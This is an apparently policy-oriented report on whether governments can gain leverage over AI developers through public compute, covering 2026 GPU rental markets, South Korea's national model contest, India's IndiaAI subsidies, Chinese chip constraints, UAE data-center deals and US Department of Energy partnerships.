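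Musk rents out large clusters, so he has a reason to say they are in demand. His company's price cuts for small clusters fit his account. But Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. Large blocks of older chips are apparently much easier to find than large blocks of new ones.

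### How spot prices can be low during a shortage

The spot price is what a customer pays for chips that nobody has reserved. SemiAnalysis's composite price for the H100 stayed near $2.80 from January to March 2026, but the firm listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February. Cloud companies often leave their on-demand prices unchanged for months, so when demand rises, chips become scarce before prices go up, and customers may be unable to rent any at the listed price.

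Spare chips are also scattered. Suppose ten data centers in different cities each have 800 idle chips. A company that needs 100 chips to run a finished model has ten sellers competing for its business, so it pays little. A company that needs 4,000 for one training run has no seller, although 8,000 chips are idle, because chips in different cities cannot exchange data quickly enough. It has to wait until a large tenant leaves or somebody builds a new cluster. Average prices for small rentals do not include the price it would have paid.

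Most public programmes allocate computing in small amounts. EuroHPC's average award is equivalent to fewer than 30 chips for a year, and small rentals were the part of the market where prices were falling at the end of 2026. A government could offer something scarcer by giving one developer a whole machine, but few public machines are big enough. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, barely above the size at which Musk said prices were still rising, and giving all of it to one developer would mean removing every other user.

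### Rationing in 2026

SemiAnalysis, which helps AI companies find chips, had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026. Half the cloud companies it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some paid Amazon $14 an hour for B200s on the spot market, and others sublet parts of their clusters.

AI developers also ration how much each customer can use their models. devtake (2026) reports that Anthropic doubled the limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, when it rented 220,000 GPUs from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. This suggests that a lack of chips had kept the limits low, but the evidence is thin. devtake dates the change to the first quarter, whereas SpaceX's stock market filing dates the rental agreements to May, and developers also use limits to sell more expensive subscriptions.

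Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, 2026). One month's payment is more than EuroHPC's average annual budget. Anthropic depends on a competitor for part of its supply, and either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. A government could guarantee supply for longer, which might appeal to Anthropic even if the chips were no cheaper.

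SpaceX is itself short of chips. In December Musk publicly asked for outside capacity to run the company's chatbot, Grok, so that it could use the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data center only for training.

Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion. That was under 3% of the total, but late deliveries kept even a company with both the money and the customers from getting everything it wanted on schedule.

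By the end of the year, the shortage no longer affected everyone. Brokers suggested that some AI startups had reserved too much compute, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. Companies order early and in excess during a shortage, so part of the demand that pushed up rental prices in the spring may have been for chips that nobody needed yet.

### Why a shortage may not help a government

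Governments buy chips from the same suppliers as everyone else. SpaceX became Nvidia's largest customer in the second half of 2026, and the bank Nomura expects it to take 20 to 40% of the 72-chip racks that Nvidia ships in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？*. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, including goods other than chips. Suppliers with customers this large have little commercial reason to prioritise a public programme that orders a few thousand chips, though a government could use its legal powers to have its order filled first.

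A shortage makes the government's hardware more expensive as well. Suppose rents rise by 40% and server prices by 25%. A $2.1 billion budget that would have bought 60,000 chips now buys 48,000. Each hour of computing is worth 40% more to a developer, but the government has 20% fewer hours to give, so its total offer is worth only 12% more.

A government that bought its chips before the shortage has an advantage because it paid the earlier, lower price. But it has usually promised the computing time to researchers, who are least able to rent chips elsewhere when rental prices are high. Giving that time to a developer instead would therefore harm researchers most during a shortage, which is also when developers most want it.

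Long contracts also partly protect the biggest developers, who keep their agreed price when rents rise. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which often cover 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips each. Nearly all the new capacity of 2026 went into five-year deals. Labs also renewed their leases on older H100 clusters, which left even less for smaller customers.

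This protection is incomplete, because a developer that grows faster than it planned has to buy the extra compute at current prices, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. Even then, its contracts secured most of its supply. The companies most exposed to the shortage were startups and new AI labs, the kind over which governments already had the most influence.

### A public cluster over four years

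A public cluster of fixed size loses value in two ways. Its chips usually become cheaper to rent, and it becomes smaller relative to developers' own fleets. To see how much each matters, suppose a government buys 60,000 H100-equivalents and offers them free to a developer that already has 1.2 million, the number Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

The table starts with a rent of $2.50 an hour and reduces it by a quarter each year, about as fast as the price of one-year H100 contracts fell between late 2023 and October 2025. The last two columns show the public cluster's capacity as a percentage of the developer's, if the developer's capacity doubles or triples every year.

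| Start of year | Rent per GPU-hour | Value of a year's free use | If the developer doubles | If the developer triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | $1.31 billion | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | $1.88 | $0.99 billion | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 3 | $1.41 | $0.74 billion | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1.05 | $0.55 billion | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 5 | $0.79 | $0.42 billion | 0.3% | 0.06% |

After four years, the cluster's rental value has fallen by about two-thirds, but its size relative to the developer's computing capacity has fallen by 94% or more. The developer may not be able to triple its capacity every year for four years, though OpenAI's more than quadrupled in 2025.

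Conditions also cost the developer more as it grows. Suppose a condition costs it a week's sales each year, or about $1 billion at first. Free use of the cluster is worth more than that in the first year, so the developer might accept. If revenue doubles, the condition costs $2 billion in the second year, when free use of the cluster is worth only $0.99 billion. The government would have lost its leverage within about a year of switching the cluster on.

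A long shortage would slow the fall in rents. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that the median advertised price for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. But even if rents stayed at $2.50 an hour for all four years, the cluster would be worth $1.31 billion in the second year, well below the $2 billion cost of the condition.

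Running costs don't fall when rents do. A data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, according to Epoch AI. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so its electricity, including overheads, costs about 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 6% of the rent at $2.50 an hour and 18% at 79 cents.

To keep its cluster at 5% of the compute of a developer whose compute doubles every year, the government would have to add 60,000 H100-equivalents in the second year, 120,000 in the third and 240,000 in the fourth. But public programmes usually buy a machine and keep it for years. They may also choose the chips long before the machine opens. Isambard-AI, for example, opened in 2025 with a generation of chips that dated from 2022.

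### Does cheaper AI make old chips more useful?

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If software could deliver all of that improvement on old hardware, a public cluster could do about 13 times as much work of the same quality each year as the year before, without new chips.

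Old chips get only part of the benefit, because some of the fall comes from new hardware and some from companies cutting their prices. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says Blackwell chips can perform about 30 times as well as the H100's generation in the best conditions. But he thinks most of the improvement of the past three years came from better models, according to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*. A public cluster can run many of those models, so it becomes more useful to people whose needs stay the same, such as a hospital sorting its records or a university repeating a standard test.

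A frontier developer's needs grow because it is competing to build the best model. Any method that makes public chips more productive helps the developer's own chips at least as much. If 60,000 public chips and 1.2 million private ones all become 13 times as productive, the public cluster still adds only 5% to the developer's capacity. The private fleet will improve more than the public one because the developer keeps adding newer chips.

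Cheaper AI could still reduce the value of public chips by making developers want fewer chips. This had not happened by late 2026. B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's prices for using its models fell 49%, according to Parekh. Patel attributes this to each new model doing so many more useful tasks that demand for chips grows faster than supply.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this will last. Customers used more AI as it became cheaper, but growth in their total spending slowed sharply, especially among the heaviest users. Developers pay for their chips partly out of that revenue, so they may not be able to keep paying higher rents.

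The 13-fold fall therefore makes little difference in itself to the government's bargaining power over frontier developers. It may weaken the government's leverage over smaller users. A startup that once needed a grant of GPU-hours to run a capable model can now buy the same results from a commercial provider for very little, with no conditions about publishing or testing. It would still need the grant to train its own model.

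### When scarcity would give a government leverage

In March 2026, a government with 20,000 idle Blackwell chips in one building could have offered what almost no cloud company could. A new AI lab with money but no long contract might otherwise have had to wait until September for a cluster that size. The lab would have weighed the government's conditions against the cost of starting six months late, which could be far more than the rent. It might have agreed to safety tests or outside inspection that it would have refused a year earlier.

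Changing any part of that example would have weakened the government's offer. If researchers had already booked the machine, the government would have had nothing to offer. Twenty thousand chips spread over ten sites would have been no use for a large training run. A promise of chips in 2027 would have been worth little, because by late 2026 customers could reserve up to 20,000 GB300s from cloud companies for use from February 2027. A developer with enough capacity under contract could have turned the offer down.

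Musk's request for capacity in December suggests what a frontier developer wants in a shortage. He asked for GB300s that were already running, with good software support and physical security, and ruled out anything still in planning. A public machine would qualify only if it had the newest chips and no other users.

The tightest part of the 2026 shortage lasted less than a year, so a government that began buying chips when the shortage started would probably have received them too late. It would have to own the chips beforehand and keep them unused. That is expensive because computing time can't be stored. At $2.50 per chip per hour, leaving 20,000 chips idle would waste $438 million a year.

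A cheaper arrangement would be to lend the chips to researchers on the understanding that the government could take them back for several months during a shortage. Researchers could cope with short interruptions by saving their work regularly, but a student with a thesis to finish could not easily wait half a year. The government would also have to decide in advance that influencing one company was worth interrupting hundreds of research projects.

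## In which countries do leading developers depend on state compute?

South Korea and India lend chips to some developers that can't pay for enough of their own. China's leading developers have more money, but US export controls stop them from freely buying the best chips. The developers that want sites and capital from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are American, but they have other suppliers.

### South Korea's elimination contest

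In June 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that other organisations can adapt. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that fifteen groups of companies applied. The ministry chose five groups, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It supplies them with chips and data, assesses them about every six months, and gives the eliminated teams' share to those that remain. The total budget is about $350 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on short-term compute each week in the third quarter of 2026.

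Not all five teams in South Korea's contest needed the government's chips. For the first round, the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from two of the teams, Naver and SK Telecom, for the other three to use.

The main condition was independence, which the ministry defined as a Korean developer doing everything from designing the model to pre-training (the first and longest stage of training), according to Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. Adapting a foreign model did not count. The ministry also wanted the models to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

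The first round ended in January 2026. Standard benchmark tests counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user opinions for 25. NC AI failed on the benchmarks. Naver passed them, but the ministry disqualified it because its model contained encoders from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. Encoders turn images and sound into numbers that a language model can process.

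Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said teams could borrow an open design but had to clear its weights (parameters) and retrain it on their own data. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was minor. The two sides also disagree about how clear the rule was. Ryu said the guidelines included examples and that Naver had never asked, while Kan and colleagues say the ministry settled the details only after the teams had submitted their models.

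Naver and NC AI declined to compete for the vacant place, as did Kakao, another large internet company. In June Naver joined an Nvidia-led group of developers. NAVER Cloud (2026) says it still trains its own model, HyperCLOVA X, from scratch, but in a press release NAVER says it is basing its models on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. If the press release is right, the ministry's rule drove away one of the country's strongest developers, and it then relied more on foreign technology. Naver was able to leave because it had its own chips and was planning a one-gigawatt data center.

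Motif Technologies, which took the vacant place, was far more dependent on state compute. It had fewer than 30 employees, $17 million in funding raised, and 768 Nvidia B200 chips. The ministry was lending each team about that many chips, so the state apparently supplied all of Motif's. Kan and colleagues estimate that computing for its model, Motif 3, cost about $15 million including experiments, which would have used nearly all the money the company had raised.

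Motif met the conditions. It trained its model from scratch, released it openly and scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). But the ministry eliminated Motif in August. Ryu explained that it had done less well on usability, and Kan and colleagues report that both the experts and the users ranked it last. Motif objected that the scoring formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four points, but its three rivals were still competing in October.

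This is the clearest case of a developer depending on state compute, but weaker evidence that the conditions changed anyone's conduct. Motif had released a small model trained from scratch in June 2025, before the ministry picked any teams, and the state's chips let it train a larger one. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had trained language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Naver, the only team that clearly wanted to do something the conditions prohibited, left.

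### The third round and a bigger project

Each of the three remaining teams now gets about 1,000 B200s. Renting them for six months costs about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). The ministry will pick two finalists, but reports differ on when. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) gives a deadline of the end of 2026, while the slightly later *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) gives February 2027.

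By then the ministry had concluded that the contest would not produce a frontier model. Ryu said that competition had entered a different phase after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April, and the contestants told him that reaching the frontier would take a much larger project. The government has therefore set aside 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for a second programme, due to start in March 2027. Most of the money is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. The government will take shares in return, and companies must match its investment.

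Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that the ministry had first planned to give this work to the contest's two winners. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"* (서, 2026) reports that it chose an open call, and shares instead of grants, because going from 1,000 chips per company to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism. An opposition member put the total at 16 trillion won, with 11 trillion from companies, which would leave the government providing less than a third. The government set the rules for Motif almost alone, but it can't build a frontier model without the large companies, so it will have to negotiate with them.

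### India's subsidised chips

By July 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours from 15 providers, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 GPU-hours per project, or four or five chips running for a year.

Model builders get much more. In 2025 the government allotted 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup that makes models for Indian languages. That is almost 18 million GPU-hours, about twice the total for all 237 projects, so the total probably omits at least some of the model builders' allocations. At $2.50 an hour, Sarvam's chips would have cost $45 million to rent, more than the $41 million it had raised from investors in 2023.

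In return for the subsidy, the government wanted an Indian model and part of the company. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes convertible instruments, which the government can exchange for shares. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, a 1 to 2% stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. That would repay much of the subsidy, but so small a share of the votes would give officials almost no control.

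Sarvam delivered models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) also lists a speech model from Gnani.AI and multilingual models from BharatGen, a university-led project. In November another recipient launched its Chariot-1 models, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). These companies would probably have built Indian-language models without the programme, since that was their business, but few could have afforded to train models this large.

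Sarvam soon had alternatives. It raised $234 million in June 2026, mostly from the Indian technology company HCLTech, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). In November it announced a service that would run other developers' models, including several from China, for customers. Critics asked whether a company with subsidised chips should do this. Sarvam replied that it ran the service on chips bought with private money, and the government agreed that Sarvam had not misused government support, according to the Hindi newspaper *Amar Ujala* (2026).

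So the government's conditions on Sarvam covered only the project it had paid for. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that Sarvam should answer for the model it promised, but they think the debate missed a larger problem. They argue that the government has picked a few companies to support without building the wider industry those companies need, and that this has shaped Sarvam's commercial choices.

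### Why China's developers are short of chips

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies can't replace them all with domestic ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

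The biggest obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow over the same period, from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028.

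The chip shortage affects public programs too. Since 2022 the central government has directed new data centers to regions with cheap electricity and tried to connect them in a national network. One of the chosen areas is Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the site has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but Huawei can't make enough chips to fill them.

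### Did Chinese subsidies change developers' hardware?

Chinese cities also issue vouchers that companies can spend on computing. In 2024 the Financial Times found at least 17 cities offering them, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. At $2.50 per chip per hour, a voucher of that size would rent 6 to 13 chips for a year, which might help a startup but would make no difference to Alibaba or DeepSeek.

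In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips. The discounts were meant for large companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which had complained that those chips needed 30 to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work.

Electricity is too small a cost for the discount to matter much. For an H100 rented at $2.50 an hour, it comes to about 6% of the rent. Chinese chips that use 40% more power for the same work would raise that to 8.4%, and halving the bill would lower it to 4.2%. The discount would therefore cover the extra electricity and save less than 2% of the rent compared with Nvidia, which would hardly persuade a developer to accept slower chips and worse software.

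The Chinese government exerted stronger pressure through direct orders. In November 2025, Reuters reported that it had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. That order attached a condition to public compute. Regulators had also told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market, but that order relied on their power over private companies, not on subsidies.

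DeepSeek is the best test of whether the Chinese government has changed a leading developer's choice of hardware. It grew out of a hedge fund that bought its early Nvidia chips, so it did not start out dependent on the state. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

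By late 2026 DeepSeek had moved much further toward using Huawei chips for inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the company released software anyone can use to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei chips. The system was already serving large numbers of users, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026). Inputs averaged 98,000 tokens, and half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds.

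Developers have been slower to switch to Chinese chips for training. Feng reported in June 2026, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, that Huawei chips had been good enough to refine a DeepSeek model but that Chinese chip makers still struggled with training. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Meituan, a delivery company, may be an exception. It says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

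*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) explains DeepSeek's move mainly as a trade: DeepSeek can't buy the computing it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove that its chips work. Shan and Patel also mention pressure to build an entirely Chinese system, and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

The export controls are therefore the most likely main cause of the change, with official pressure second. Lifting the controls would be one way to test this. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. If Chinese developers could buy that many and still chose Huawei for training, official pressure would explain more of the change than the shortage does. The Chinese government can prevent that test by blocking the imports, so it has power over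 its developers' hardware even when it supplies none of it.

### Who set the terms in the Emirates?

The UAE is planning a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, a scale that frontier developers want. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building one gigawatt of it for OpenAI under the name Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. At 130 to 180 megawatts per 100,000 chips, one gigawatt would power roughly 550,000 to 770,000 chips, a substantial addition to OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

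However, the UAE needs American chips for its data centers, which allowed the US government to set most of the terms. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Under the agreement announced in May 2025, American companies were to run data centers on the campus, and the UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting rules. Those chips would need only about a twentieth of a gigawatt of power, so the UAE will need many more US licenses.

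Even the UAE's own developers have used American suppliers. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, trained its largest Falcon model in 2023 on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon.

The UAE may have more influence through its money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that Gulf investors could gain some power over the company just by suggesting they might invest more later. He proposed raising as much as the company could without accepting other demands, and he opposed building large data centers in the Gulf. Anthropic took money from MGX in February 2026, and no concession about how it trains or tests its models has become public.

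### Did any government ask for safety?

The table compares the main cases. DeepSeek's row is the least certain, because the company discloses little about where its chips come from.

| Developer | Alternatives | State's share of its compute | What the government wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Very few | Apparently all | A model trained from scratch and released openly | Complied, then lost its support |
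| Naver | Its own chips, and Nvidia | None | A model trained from scratch | Disqualified, and did not return |
| Sarvam | Few in 2025, more in 2026 | Probably most in 2025 | Indian models and some shares | Delivered, but also offers Chinese models |
| DeepSeek | Money, but limited access to foreign chips | Unknown, probably small | Use of Chinese chips | Moved much of its inference |
| OpenAI in the UAE | Many | None at the end of 2025 | Investment and a local AI industry | The UAE accepted US terms |

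Nearly all these demands were industrial. Governments wanted domestic models, domestic chips or a share of the profits. The American conditions on the UAE concerned security, but they were meant to keep chips away from China and did not address how developers test their models.

South Korea came closest to setting a safety condition. One of the contest's benchmarks, worth 15 points out of 100, covered seven subjects, including safety (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*). If all seven counted equally, safety was worth about two points. The four teams averaged 13.05 out of 15 on this benchmark and the best scored 13.4, so safety could hardly have decided who advanced. Experts also gave LG credit for managing risk, but a team that did badly on safety could make up the points elsewhere.

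The ministry could have asked for much more by writing early access to models into the contest's rules. Motif, which had no other chips, would have found it very hard to refuse. South Korea has no legal procedure for inspecting a model before release, and its AI Safety Institute has evaluated 42 models, all of them after release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all let a government body test models before release, although the government does not supply their main computing.

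South Korea has a general AI law, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) administers, but its safety duties for the largest models begin at 10²⁶ training operations. A thousand B200s running for six months at their full theoretical speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²⁵. A team that relied on the state's chips for one round could not reach the threshold, so a contest rule would have covered models too small to trigger those duties.

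Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo security assessments and register their models. The rules mostly cover political and other prohibited content, and apply regardless of which chips a company uses. The terms Indian ministers have publicised are about Indian development and ownership.

These governments had an obvious reason not to ask for testing. They were paying for models that could catch up with American and Chinese ones, and every month of testing would have put them further behind. A government is most likely to lend chips to a company when it wants that company to move faster, so it is reluctant to enforce anything that slows the work down.

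South Korea's frontier project may change that a little. Bae cites cybersecurity threats as one reason for it, and the chips would be enough to train models that the AI law covers. The ministry planned to invite applications in December 2026, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모* (이, 2026). As a shareholder, the government could also keep some influence over the companies after they had spent its money, which it could not do with Motif.

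## What do US national laboratories and AI companies get from each other?

The governments of South Korea and India could mainly offer their developers chips and money. The US Department of Energy also has 17 national laboratories, where scientists design nuclear weapons and run experiments that few companies could repeat. Frontier developers have worked closely with these laboratories since 2025. In most of these partnerships, the companies supply the models and much of the compute, so the government has little compute to withhold from them.

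### From one supercomputer to the Genesis Mission

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI presented the deal as part of its effort to work with the new Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, about 0.15% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The machine runs the model for government researchers, so OpenAI didn't gain the use of those chips.

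Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that it moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 model on it by August. The users come from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that look after US nuclear weapons. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that they have used Venado to study how plutonium ages.

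More than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day testing AI models on problems from their own fields and gave the developers structured feedback, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). In July 2025 Livermore began offering Anthropic's Claude to its staff of about 10,000.

President Trump turned this scattered work into a national programme, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), directed the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models on one platform. The goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

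By December 2025, 24 organisations had signed memorandums of understanding with the US Department of Energy. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among them, along with chip makers and cloud companies. OpenAI describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information, with later agreements to cover particular projects. Anthropic offered its models and a team of engineers to build tools for the laboratories, according to *US Energy Department signs AI collaboration deals with Big Tech*. The wording varies between companies, and FedScoop reports that one startup, Radical AI, negotiated changes to suit its specialism.

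In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 federal agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). By October the Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects. Twelve larger awards totaled $159 million, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). They averaged $13 million each, about what Anthropic spent on short-term compute every six hours in the third quarter. The projects include a simulation of a fusion reactor and a search for better ways to extract rare-earth elements.

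Companies have also pledged resources. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) put their commitments at more than $800 million. In October, 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That total may include some of the earlier pledges. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. OpenAI's pledge equals about a day and a half of its compute spending for 2026, and probably costs it less than $200 million, since a company can value credits at its own retail prices.

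### Who owns the new machines?

The Department of Energy used to buy its supercomputers outright. It wrote the specification, paid the manufacturer and decided who could use the machine. In October 2025 it announced a different model for several new supercomputers. A department official told Reuters that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would host the machines, and both would share the computing power.

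The table lists what the department and its partners have announced. They have not disclosed how they will divide the capacity of any shared machine.

| Machine and laboratory | Size | Money and ownership | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle; owner not disclosed | Due in the first half of 2026, apparently late |
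| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Includes industry investment; owner not disclosed | Planned |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | 14th in the world ranking | Part of a $1 billion deal with AMD; companies supply the machine | Running |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | Not disclosed | Part of the same deal | Delivery due in 2028 |
| Mission and Vision, Los Alamos | Not disclosed | No shared ownership announced | Due in 2027 and 2028 |

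Argonne, near Chicago, is to have the largest machine. Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer* describes three phases of its partnership. Oracle first gives researchers access to its existing computers, then the partners install Equinox, and then Solstice. In October 2025, the plan was to open Equinox, the smaller machine, in the first half of 2026 (Marshall 2025, *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*). But when Lux went live in November 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir 2026) called it the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, which suggests that Equinox was not yet running.

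Lux was also late, starting up a little over a year after the October 2025 announcement, when the partners had expected it to take about six months. It entered the TOP500 ranking at number 14, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). The ranking is based on the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, so it is a poor guide to how Lux compares with a developer's AI cluster.

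Discovery may be closer to an ordinary government purchase. Oak Ridge asked for bids in 2024 on a successor to its Frontier supercomputer, well before the department adopted the new model, and AMD described the $1 billion as a mix of public and private money.

Mission and Vision also look more traditional. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is building them with Nvidia chips, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which runs the Department of Energy's weapons programme. Mission will do classified work, so the government could hardly share it with a company's customers. Los Alamos engineers helped shape the design and say their work sped up memory access on their hardest problems. The laboratories influenced the Control Data 6600 and the Cray-1 in much the same way. This gives them influence over chip and computer makers, but not over how OpenAI or Anthropic trains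 a model.

Solstice is the only machine on the list whose size alone might interest a frontier developer. A Blackwell chip does at least twice the work of an H100, so Solstice's 100,000 Blackwells would equal at least 200,000 H100s, a sixth of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If Anthropic's capacity has tripled since then, Solstice would equal about 6% of it.

The government may not be able to offer much of that to anyone. If Oracle and Nvidia pay for the machine and keep part of its capacity, they can presumably choose the customers for their part. The department's own part would go mainly to scientists. Its contribution is the site, the staff and access to perhaps 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, so any conditions on the companies' half would depend on how badly they needed those things. (The department is also inviting companies to build entirely private data centers on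 its land.)

Shared ownership therefore gets the laboratories more chips than their budgets would buy, but they give up some control over them. A laboratory that hosts someone else's machine has to negotiate to remove a user, whereas it could order a user off a machine it owned.

### What the companies get

The laboratories give frontier developers demanding users. A chemist who has spent 20 years on one problem can find mistakes in a model's answer that an ordinary tester would miss, and the developer can use that feedback to improve its next model. A model that solves a problem in fusion or materials science is also good advertising for its developer. OpenAI, which hopes to sell to other scientific institutions, has a division for this work.

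The companies also gain political goodwill. The White House has featured their pledges prominently in its announcements, and a developer that helps nuclear scientists can cite that work to officials who doubt its loyalty or value.

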